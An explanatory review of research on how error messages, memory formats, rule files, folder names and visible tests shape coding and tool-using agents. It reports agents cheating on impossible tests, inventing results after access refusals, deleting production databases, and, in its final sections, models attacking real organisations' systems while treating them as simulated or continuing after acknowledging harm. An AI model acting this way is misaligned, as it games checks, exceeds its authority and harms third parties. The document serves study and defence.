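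Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company also removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for more advanced models. This fits the idea that text written for older models can hinder newer ones, but Xu and Wu tested no Claude models, so their results don't show how Claude would respond to an unsuitable error message.

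### When the cause alone makes agents stop

A suggested step is an instruction, so the harm done by the terminal command isn't clear evidence of implicit guidance. The rate-limit results are better evidence. The table shows average recovery across the five models for four of the seven failure types.

| Text | Wrong unit or format | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
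| "Operation failed." | 83% | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause alone | 79% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and correct step, first wording | 82% | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and correct step, second wording | 82% | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a step with the wrong target | 81% | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Cause and a step outside the agent's tools | 81% | 45% | 0% | 8% |

When a tool reached its rate limit, agents recovered in 59% of runs after the message "Operation failed." but in only 5% after a message that identified the rate limit as the cause. Neither message contained an instruction. When a login had expired, however, identifying the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%.

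The agents seem to have worked out what each cause of an error usually calls for, such as logging in when a session has lapsed or not calling again immediately after hitting a rate limit. A general habit of retrying after errors wouldn't produce this pattern.

The error message's wording made almost no difference when the mistake was in the call itself. In one scenario, the call gave an amount of fuel as "40 gallons" where the tool required a number. The agent could see this mistake in the conversation, whatever the error message contained. The same was true of calls with missing fields, calls to the wrong tool and calls for resources that didn't exist. Across these four types, the recovery rate with every error message was within four points of the rate with "Operation failed."

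Detailed messages can still help with malformed calls. The mistakes above were easy to spot, but others depend on facts the agent doesn't have. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a flight search rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the error message includes the current date. Without that date, an agent with no clock might try another past date.

### Was stopping wrong?

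Agents recovered from rate-limit errors in 6% of runs when the message gave the correct step as "Wait before retrying.", and in 88% when it used wording such as "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again". Xu and Wu recommend the second wording, but their test didn't enforce any wait, so an agent could retry immediately and still pass.

In a real service, an immediate retry would probably hit the same limit. An agent without a clock or a wait tool can let time pass only by ending its turn, and a user who is told the service is busy can ask again later. Many of the agents that the experiment counted as failing may therefore have acted sensibly. Xu and Wu acknowledge that stopping after a rate-limit message fits web conventions.

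The result for the wrong step also suggests that the agents didn't consider the limit very carefully. When a message gave the cause and then told the agent to apply a tool to the wrong target, agents recovered in 66% of runs, far more than when it gave the cause alone. Xu and Wu found that agents repeated the failed call even when the suggested step named a different tool. The agents may have taken any instruction to act as a signal to keep going.

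An error message that names the call to repeat is still useful if something else handles the delay. The scaffold could wait the required time before sending the call, or give the agent a tool for waiting. The message should also state how long to wait, as Anthropic's example does, though an agent without a clock couldn't tell when that example's 60 seconds had passed. A fairer experiment would enforce the limit, give agents a way to wait, and count the calls they make too early.

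### The same guidance in different places

Where an error message appears in the conversation can also affect the agent's next step. In November 2026, Woo and colleagues reported testing this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error. The guidance for temporary faults included "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." For errors that the agent couldn't fix, the guidance was to inform the user.

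In the first experiment, the researchers either left the error in the tool result or removed the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's message. They tested both versions with and without guidance, using tools that only read data. Two of the models behaved in opposite ways:

| What the model read | Qwen3-8B repeated the call after a temporary fault | Qwen3-8B stopped when it should | Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after a temporary fault | Llama-3.1-8B stopped when it should |
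|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool result | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Error in the tool result, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note in the user's message | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Note in the user's message, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B almost never retried when the guidance was in the tool result, but always did when the same sentence was in the user's message. The effect of placement varied by model. With guidance in the tool result, Qwen3.5-9B retried in 97% of cases, but Gemma 4 12B in only 23%. Moving an error without guidance into the user's message often led Qwen3-8B to make another call when it should have stopped.

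Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling the tool after errors it couldn't fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again." to the note didn't make it stop in any of 60 attempts. The model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it.

In a second experiment based on this finding, Woo and colleagues compared removing the failed call with keeping it and adding the same note in a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original conversation, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with the call kept and the message added. Across all models, keeping the call and adding the message produced the right action 4 to 5 percentage points more often than removing the call, but almost all of that gain came from the Llama models.

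These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of position. The note repeats the failed call, its inputs and the error, whereas guidance inside a tool result adds only one sentence, so some of the benefit could come from the repetition. The comparison between removing and keeping the call is cleaner because the note's wording was identical in both.

### Mixed results on longer tasks

Woo and colleagues tested the approach on whole tasks from two public benchmarks by building it into the software that runs the models. The software checked for signs of an error, guessed the type of error from the wording, and added the note and guidance in a new user message.

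ToolMaze makes a tool fail at one point in a task. With added messages, the pass rate on tasks with visible errors rose by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. For the smaller models, most of the gain came from tasks with temporary faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The pass rate on tasks without a fault showed no clear change.

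The comparison runs had no guidance anywhere, so the gain doesn't show that placement alone helped. ToolMaze also requires a model to call the failed tool at least twice to pass a task with a temporary fault, so guidance to retry closely matches what the benchmark scores.

Identifying the error correctly seems to have mattered more than where the guidance was placed. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and none for 66.3%. When the researchers supplied the exact type of each error, pass rates rose by a further 17 to 19 points, even though the guidance was in the tool result, where it had generally worked less well.

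On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 multi-turn tasks, the added messages made no measurable difference. Scores on visible errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Loud/Quiet measures how closely the final state of the simulated services matches the correct one, and Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting a single step may not change that state. Supplying the exact kind of error didn't help either, so poor detection can't fully explain the result.

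Moving error text into a user message also carries a security risk. Models are meant to give user messages more authority than tool results, so an attacker who controls the error text could exploit that authority. Woo and colleagues didn't test for such attacks.

### Stopping and reporting after a refusal

An error message that tells an agent to retry or log in again can suit a fault, where the service fails to do something the agent is allowed to request. The same advice is wrong after a refusal, where the agent isn't allowed to have what it requested, because it treats a decision about access as a technical problem. At best the agent wastes time, and it may also keep working toward a result it has no legitimate way to produce.

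Woo and colleagues ran a small test of how a coding agent responds to an access error, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each of the six tasks required data from a service that returned a 403 error and a message that the request needed a token. Without added guidance, the agent with the smaller model made an average of 7.7 requests to the service, reported the access problem in 67% of runs, and wrote a results file in 33%. With the larger model, it made an average of 3.8 requests, reported the problem in 50% of runs, and wrote a results file in 50%. The agent must have made up the contents of these files, because it never received the data.

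When the agent was told that retrying wouldn't help and that it should inform the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. It made one request each time and never wrote a results file. Twelve runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is large. It shows that an agent can fail by continuing after an error as well as by giving up.

In Xu and Wu's "missing permission" scenarios, a message naming the login tool raised recovery from 0% to 53%. A fresh login restored the permission in these scenarios, so they resemble an expired login more than a real refusal, and the result gives little support to the opposite advice. If the refusal had been real, the agents that stopped when given only the cause would have been right, but the experiment's measure of recovery would have counted them as failures.

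A refusal message should state what the service refused and tell the agent to stop and report it. For `send_email`, it could read: "Email not sent. This account may not email people outside the company. Stop and tell the user." The message should not list valid alternatives. They help when the agent mistypes an ID, but after a refusal they could encourage it to look for another way to get the same result.

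Servers can't always distinguish a refusal from a fault. Woo and colleagues' software misclassified 3.9% of ToolMaze's visible errors as temporary when they were permanent, so it added advice to retry when the model should have stopped. When the kind of error was unclear, the software added no guidance. Server developers can likewise state what they know about the cause and leave out the next step. If they know that the service has refused a request, they can tell the agent to report the refusal, which any agent can do without a terminal, login or other tool.

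## How memory formats affect what an agent keeps and changes

A saved note can affect what an agent does days later, while an error message usually matters for a few steps. Agents on long tasks keep progress logs, task lists and summaries because a new session starts without the earlier conversation. Some scaffolds also keep memory blocks, which are labeled sections of text about a subject such as the user. A model usually writes these notes itself, whereas people write most of the rule files in a workspace.

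### From a remark to a decision

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) followed a note about Alice, a fictional employee with "viewer" clearance, through Mem0. Mem0 is a product that uses a language model to turn conversations into stored facts.

1. **Writing.** A user mentions that Alice was promoted to admin. Mem0 stores this as a plain fact about her clearance and drops the detail that it came from a passing remark.
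2. **Retrieval.** Alice later asks for access to something. Mem0 finds the stored fact, and the scaffold adds it to the context of an agent that controls access.
3. **Decision.** The agent has no other record of Alice's clearance, so it grants the request.

All five models that Kwon tested granted every request an admin could make. A remark that is true when the user makes it can also lead to wrong grants. In another test, Alice had been an admin but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem, a similar product. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the note and the agent made no wrong grants.

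Kwon put the false claim directly into the agents' context in different wordings to find out what they were responding to. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

Adding a label that a note was unverified worked less reliably than wording the note tentatively. When a note gave the clearance as fact but added that nobody had verified it, wrong grants fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 77% to 71% for Llama 3.1 70B, and not at all for GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Kwon concludes that agents ignore such labels, which is too strong given the result for Claude.

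An instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong grants, but when the note was correct, it also made agents refer every request to a person. Two other remedies worked better. Telling the model that writes the memories to preserve the user's tentative wording reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and giving the agent a staff directory to check eliminated wrong grants in all three models tested. These percentages don't show how often such errors happen in real use, because Kwon built the scenarios so that the decision depended on one note, and because the percentages partly reflect the mix of requests.

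### How a format can imply a rule

A memory format can affect what a model writes down as well as how it reads a note later. *DimMem* (2026) prompts the model to store every memory as a fact, an episode or part of a user profile, and to leave out anything that fits none of these.

A required field in a memory format, like one in a tool's schema, can lead a model to make something up. The format in *MemBubble* (2026) lets the model leave some fields empty, such as emotion, but requires it to give each memory a confidence of 0.1, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95. An agent that later reads "0.8" may take it for a careful judgment, even if the model had no basis for the number.

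Size limits also affect what an agent keeps. *MemBuilder* (2026) uses a core memory block about the user. The model adds to the block until it is 90% full, and after that it reorganizes the whole text. Each rewrite may lose a word like "probably". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, "dreaming", that reviews past sessions and revises stored memories. Developers can let it make changes automatically, or check the changes first and perhaps notice a lost qualifier.

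The status of each item in a task list can guide an agent. An agent will probably read an entry marked "false" or "todo" as unfinished work, even without an instruction to complete it. Some scaffolds add explicit rules. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt requires the model to mark exactly one task as in progress, and the scaffold shows it the list before every turn. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), software enforces the same rule by moving the previous task back to "todo" when the agent starts another, so a list with only one task in progress doesn't show that the model is good at following the rule.

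Headings and labels can make a guess look settled. Suppose an agent writes "The login test fails because the clock is wrong" after a single failed run. If the note is under "Guesses", the agent might check the clock in a later session, but if it is under "Lessons", the agent might work around the supposed fault without checking. *Use and Disuse* (2026) labels memories as good, bad or neutral, and its prompt explains that the labels describe how something turned out, not how certain it is. The prompt also says that being written in prose doesn't make a memory less certain than a tool result. This advice would be risky in a system like Mem0, which can record hearsay as fact. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) instead links each lesson to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies to the current task.

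These examples show how developers design memory but don't measure how much each choice matters. None compares the same notes under different headings, so an effect from a heading such as "Lessons" is plausible but untested here.

### JSON and Markdown task lists

The best-known claim about memory formats comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), a November 2025 post about coding projects that take many sessions. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarizes the post, a first agent expanded a request for a copy of Anthropic's claude.ai website into more than 200 features. It saved them in a JSON file and marked each one as not yet passing its tests. An entry might look like this:

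```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A user can rename a conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open a conversation and change its title",
    "Reload the page and check the title"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In Markdown, a simple text format with headings and lists, the same feature could be a line with an empty checkbox. Anthropic chose JSON because its model was less likely to improperly change or delete entries in JSON than in Markdown. Such edits could let an agent appear to finish a feature by deleting it or making its test easier.

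Anthropic presented this as an engineering observation and published no numbers. According to Seven Mental's Chinese-language notes on the post, the coding agent also had a rule to change only the `passes` field and never delete or edit the test descriptions. The benefit could therefore come from the JSON syntax, the separate status field, the rule, or some combination. A model may also have learned in training that JSON usually holds data for programs, while people freely rewrite Markdown documents.

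Later studies of formats measure other things, and their results don't all favor JSON:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fat-Cat* (2026) | An agent's saved state in four formats | JSON had the lowest task accuracy, at 74.2% |
| *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) | Formats for the input to a coding agent | One model solved 14.7% of tasks with JSON and 30.7% with Markdown |
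| *LatentMD* (2026) | Whether models write well-formed text | JSON was always valid, but models misplaced the boundaries of Markdown blocks |
| *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) | Instructions in Markdown or plain text | Neither format was reliably better across five models |

*Fat-Cat* is the most relevant because it concerns what an agent saves, but it measured task success, not unwanted edits. The coding comparison used base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, so it is weak evidence about the models developers normally use. These results don't contradict Anthropic's observation, because a model could work less well with JSON and still be less likely to tamper with it.

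A direct test would put the same features, status fields and editing rule into both formats, then count how many descriptions the agent changed or deleted. It would need current models, since behavior like this can change from one model to the next. In a later post about its coding scaffolds, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit. The scaffold therefore cleared the context and passed a structured handoff to a new agent. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not show this behavior, and Anthropic dropped the context resets.

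Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* also recommends JSON or another structured format for test results and task status, but for a different reason: to help Claude understand what the data should contain. AI Engineer notes on its page about a 2026 talk that the format itself doesn't prevent destructive edits. To prevent them, a developer could deny the agent direct access to the file and provide a tool that changes only `passes`. The agent could still mark a feature as passing without testing it.

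### The same doubt in different forms

Memories written as free prose and as JSON usually differ in content as well as format. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that a model filling in a structured record also resolves ambiguities and makes emotions explicit. It proposes turning every memory back into prose before the tested model reads it, to isolate the effect of those content changes.

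Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, did the reverse, keeping the content fixed and changing only its form. Each of 60 claims came with a source and a degree of certainty, which appeared either in brackets or in labeled fields. A made-up claim would look like this:

```
The Berlin office closes in June (per a colleague; rumor)

The Berlin office closes in June
SOURCE: a colleague
CERTAINTY: rumor
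```

A model then compressed eight notes, including the test claim, into a summary of 25 or 12 words. A second model, which wasn't shown the claim's original form, judged whether the summary stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or left it out.

| Form of the doubt | Still qualified after compression, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| In labeled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |

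The fields helped by about 15 points in both models. Kwon then published a prediction, repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and found a gain of 15.6 points. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored doubtful claims as plain fact 28% of the time when the doubt was in brackets and 11% of the time when it was in fields.

Kwon also tried forms between these two. Adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points, while padding the note with irrelevant text helped neither. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences, instead of short phrases outside brackets, added 12.5 points for Haiku but almost nothing for Sonnet. Kwon found no clear overall difference between labeled fields and full sentences. Stating the doubt explicitly seems to be what matters, and a developer can do that without a special format.

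The format caused problems when sources disagreed, because its single source field had to hold both accounts, as in "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". Brackets did better on such claims, among others.

This is the only test here that changes the form of a memory and nothing else, so the evidence on format is limited. It covers two models from one company, and the effect was small except under very tight word limits. Kwon wrote all the claims, and in most of the analysis the model that compressed the notes was also the judge, although hand labels and a check with ordinary software showed the main result in the same direction.

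Memory notes can lose information about time as well as doubt. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) studies whether stored notes preserve grammar that marks something as temporary, as in "I'm driving a van" compared with "I drive a van". Its title indicates that consolidation removes this distinction.

The experiment on summaries also did not test the decisions agents later make from them. A labeled certainty field may survive compression, but in Alice's case some agents acted on a claim despite a label casting doubt on it. Until someone tests both steps together, it is safer to put the doubt in the claim itself ("Alice may be an admin") as well as in a field.

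### Remembering a preference and acting on it

An agent can also store a fact correctly and then fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 preferences and personal facts for 50 fictional users. In a conversation, the user stated each one directly, mentioned it in passing, or only implied it.

The researchers then ran two separate tests on the same item. For a pollen allergy, the "know" test asked whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The "act" test asked for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. A model judged whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer written without any memory. The utilization rate is the share of remembered items that the agent also acted on:

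utilization rate = (passed both tests) / (passed the "know" test)

Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems. Even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full conversation history in its context, acted on only about two thirds of what it remembered. The table shows six systems built on GPT-4o mini:

| System | What the model receives | Utilization rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory system | The full history | 16.3% |
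| Zep | Facts from a graph that links people, things and dates | 16.7% |
| BM25 | Passages found by keyword | 17.2% |
| Search with text-embedding-3-large | Passages found by similarity of meaning | 31.8% |
| Self-RAG | Passages, when the model decides to search | 35.3% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 54.6% |

The choice of memory system clearly affected the rate, but structure alone can't explain the difference. Mem0 and Zep both turn conversations into structured facts, yet one more than tripled the rate and the other barely changed it. The systems also differ in what they save, how they search and how much text they return. Each rate covers only the items that the system retained, so the rates are based on different sets of items.

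A follow-up gives better evidence that form matters. In the 722 cases where Mem0 passed the "know" test but failed the "act" test, Feng and colleagues gave the model the original passage of conversation. That fixed 31% of the failures, probably because the search had missed the relevant text. Another 53% were fixed only by a plain sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The remaining 16% failed even with the sentence.

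The plain sentence differed from the conversation in content as well as format, because it stated conclusions that the conversation might only have implied. Still, the result suggests that a scaffold should save the conclusion an agent will need as well as the passage it came from. This may matter most for health, where the systems had the lowest utilization rates on average. Saving conclusions also carries the risk seen with Alice, because a model can record an inference as a fact, for example by writing "has a pollen allergy" after one mention of sneezing.

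### Copying past actions

Some memories record how an agent completed a task, so that it can do similar tasks faster. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, a pattern it calls "experience-following." In tests with a driving agent, storing flawed records significantly lowered performance, even when those records closely matched the new task.

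The harm from flawed records is stronger evidence of copying, because an agent that judged each record on its merits should have rejected more of the flawed ones. The link between similar tasks and similar outputs is weaker evidence, since similar tasks often call for similar actions. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, also reports that agents tend to follow past successes, and that a record tied too closely to its original situation can cause errors when circumstances change slightly.

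Numbered steps in a memory record could encourage an agent to treat a past run as a procedure. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) gives each stored experience a "when to use" field and compares that field with each new request to decide what to retrieve. One record, for users who want to trade shares, lists these steps: get the time, update the market status, then place the order if the market is open and the user decides to trade. If the earlier run had succeeded without the condition about the user's decision, its record could lead the agent to place an order for someone who only wanted to know whether the market was open.

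Rewriting old runs as general advice might prevent some of this copying, but it brings back the problem of lost detail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, calls the usual methods for turning specific events into general knowledge fragile and hard to validate. To distinguish copying from sensible reuse, researchers could give agents two records of the same task that are identical except that one includes an unnecessary step, such as emailing a manager after each order. An agent that sends the email only when the record includes it is copying the step, because the task doesn't require it.

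## How directories, file names and existing files guide an agent

Besides the notes it saves for itself, a coding agent reads rule files, source code, tests and documentation, stored in folders that people named for their own purposes.

### Where a rule file applies

Scaffolds for coding agents commonly load a project's main rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start. Subfolders can have their own rule files, and *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scaffold loads one of these only when the agent works with files in that subfolder.

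Suppose an online shop's project looks like this:

```
shop/
  AGENTS.md       "Run the tests before you finish."
  website/
    menu.py
  payments/
    AGENTS.md     "Ask before changing how refunds work."
    refunds.py
```

An agent that edits `menu.py` reads only the first rule, while one that edits `refunds.py` reads both. If a developer moves `refunds.py` into `website`, an agent working on it no longer reads the refund rule, even though the rule hasn't changed. If the developer instead moves the refund rule into the top-level AGENTS.md, an agent reads it even when editing only `menu.py`.

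"Ask before changing how refunds work" is an explicit instruction wherever it is stored, but its location determines whether and when the agent reads it. Location might also affect how the agent interprets a rule. For example, "Amounts are in cents" probably refers to payment code if the file is in `payments`, and to the whole shop if the file is in the top-level directory. An experimenter could test this effect on interpretation by pasting the same rule into the context each time and changing only the path shown above it.

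It is easier to show that a file's name affects whether an agent loads it. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code nine tasks that each depended on one rule, and ran each task four times with each file name. The agent followed the rule in 32 of 36 runs when the file containing it was named CLAUDE.md, and in 14 of 36 when it was named AGENTS.md, because Claude Code doesn't automatically load a file with that name. Eight of those 14 runs came from two tasks in which another model had followed the rule without seeing it. In the other six, Claude may have opened the file itself or followed the rule by chance.

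A developer can't easily fix this by changing the wording. One of the nine tasks depended on a rule that the file described as having the highest priority, and no agent followed that rule in any scaffold tested.

### Existing code and documents as examples

An agent adding a function to a project has often read the functions around it. If they all ignore errors, the new one might too. The agent may be copying blindly, or it may be following good practice, since programmers generally want new code to match the old.

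The effect of misleading documentation is better established. Zhang and colleagues gave agents programming tasks for particular versions of two software libraries and varied which documentation they received:

| Documentation supplied | Matplotlib tasks passed | Torch tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| For the right version | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| For other versions only | 52.7% | 37.8% |

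Agents passed about half as many Torch tasks with the wrong documents as with none. They evidently knew how to do many of these tasks, but followed the documents instead. This is only indirect evidence about whether agents imitate code, because documentation, unlike a neighboring function, is meant to explain how a library works.

To test directly whether existing code guides an agent, an experimenter could use two copies of a project that behave identically but format dates with different libraries. The experimenter would ask for a new function that formats dates and record which library the agent chose. Repeating the test with a fault in the existing code, such as storing passwords unencrypted, would show whether agents copy faults as readily as harmless conventions. Adding a rule against the fault would show whether the agent follows the rule or the surrounding code.

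### Tests that the agent can see or edit

Programmers write tests to check whether code works, and an agent can learn from them what counts as finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when the tests contradict the task. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that no correct solution could pass, and therefore counted any pass as cheating. In one case, the right answer was 2 and the altered test required 3. They told agents not to modify the tests, and in the strictest prompt they also told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

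When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the larger software tasks with self-contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the solvable tasks and reduced cheating, especially by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

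These results don't show that access changes an agent's willingness to cheat, because Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheating. An agent can hardly match a wrong answer that it can't see. In the read-only condition, they also restored any edited tests before scoring, so an agent that tried to edit a test could still count as honest. To test whether access works as a cue, an experimenter could leave the tests editable in every run, label them read-only in half the runs, and count attempted edits.

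Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on a set of shorter problems. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time with looser prompts, but with the strictest prompt GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Some of the cheating under the loosest prompt was arguably obedience, because that prompt told the agent to "pass all tests". On the larger software tasks, switching from a looser prompt to a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

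Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and end the run worked better there. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Gomez's reporting tool had a similar effect on newer models.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave seven of these impossible software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 46 runs without added pressure, none of them edited a protected test. But Zhang counted only edits to the tests, and GPT-5 had cheated in several other ways in the earlier study, so newer models may still cheat. Gomez counted other methods as well and still found cheating in frontier models.

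Zhang also told the models that another agent had edited the test without being punished, but none of them edited it in 53 runs. Precedent evidently had little effect when editing was explicitly banned, though it might have more when no rule covers the action.

A forged message granting permission to edit the test had more effect. Sol edited the test in two of seven runs when it had a command line and a text editor, and in none of seven when it had to write each change as a formal patch. It seriously considered the edit in five runs with the command line and editor, and in one with patches only. Easier access may have led Sol to act on its doubts more often, but there were few runs, and the command line and editor also let it do more in general.

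### One task in `scratch` and in `production`

Folder names may affect how careful an agent is. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate orders from `orders.csv` in two runs that differ only in the name of the folder holding the file, which is `scratch` in one and `production` in the other. The agent sees that name when it lists the files, and again in the path each time it opens or changes one.

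The agent might overwrite the file in `scratch`, but in `production` it might first save a copy, show the user which rows it plans to delete, or ask for confirmation. Both choices would be sensible, since programmers use "scratch" for temporary work and "production" for systems that customers rely on. But names can mislead. Somebody may have left the only copy of the orders in `scratch`, and a film company could keep last year's shooting schedules in `production`.

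This effect of a folder's name is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it. A controlled comparison would include a third folder with a neutral name, such as `folder_b`, and count how often the agent overwrote the file without a backup in each folder. The experimenter could then repeat the test with "This file is a disposable copy" added to every prompt. If the difference between folders disappeared, the agent was probably using the name as evidence about the file. If it remained, a learned association with the word would be the better explanation.

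Real incidents give reason not to depend on such a label. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. In another reported case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups. These reports have no comparison group, so a label might still make deletion rarer. A developer who needs to rule out deletion should deny the agent permission to delete.

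### Names that suggest an owner

Names can also suggest who owns something, and there is some experimental evidence for this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

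In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An internal research model stopped its attack after it came across a real company's name, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. The real name seems to have made some difference, but much too little to protect the company.

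In a separate incident, the name of a rule file misled Claude Mythos 5. The model found a CLAUDE.md file in a stranger's software project and often inferred from it that the project's maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, call this inference invalid because people who use AI coding assistants also keep such files. They found the inference in the model's reasoning but didn't test the model without the file, so the file's effect on the attack is unknown.

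### Signs of a simulation

An agent may also look for signs that its whole setting is a test, and it can learn more from its workspace than the developers intend. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

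The 2026 security incidents show the opposite error, in which a model treats a real setting as a simulation. In the most serious of the four incidents Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, but in its reasoning it kept describing the internet as simulated.

Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run separately to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real at only three points, or about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies for a judgment, while the original model often didn't address the question. But silence doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original model described the results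 as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions.

The incident with the CLAUDE.md file happened in July 2026, during AISI's own testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into the stranger's project. AISI (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

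Both organizations then replayed their incidents with edited text, using simulated tools to continue the runs. The table shows how Mythos 5 responded.

| What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: signs that the systems were real | The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
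| Anthropic: a line stating outright that the connection was to the public internet | It never continued with the original plan, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| AISI: 16 edits stating or suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise | It continued the attack in every replay |
| AISI: the same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | It continued in 3 of 25 replays |

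The first row covers the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote about them but had no clear effect on what it did. In one replay, it wrote that it might be looking at the real repository and that it was "proceeding regardless".

AISI found a similar gap between what models said and what they did. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked after all 16 edits. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

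### When an explicit statement or the task prevails

One plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but several failed to stop it in AISI's. Where the text appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result. AISI edited a summary of the agent's earlier work, but the summary still contained statements that contradicted the edits. AISI then let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

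Another of Anthropic's tests supports this explanation. The researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. Still, the two organizations replayed different incidents, so position may not be the only reason.

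AISI's results also suggest that prohibiting an action works better than stating facts that imply the agent shouldn't take it. The 16 edits gave the model reasons to stop but left it to draw the conclusion, and it never did. When the added section explicitly ruled out the attack, the model stopped in 22 of 25 replays. *Propensity Inference*, a broader study by AISI researchers Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, fits this pattern. It measured how 12 features of an agent's environment affected unsanctioned behavior. Instructions about goals, about acting independently, and against doing things that people wouldn't approve of had some of the largest effects.

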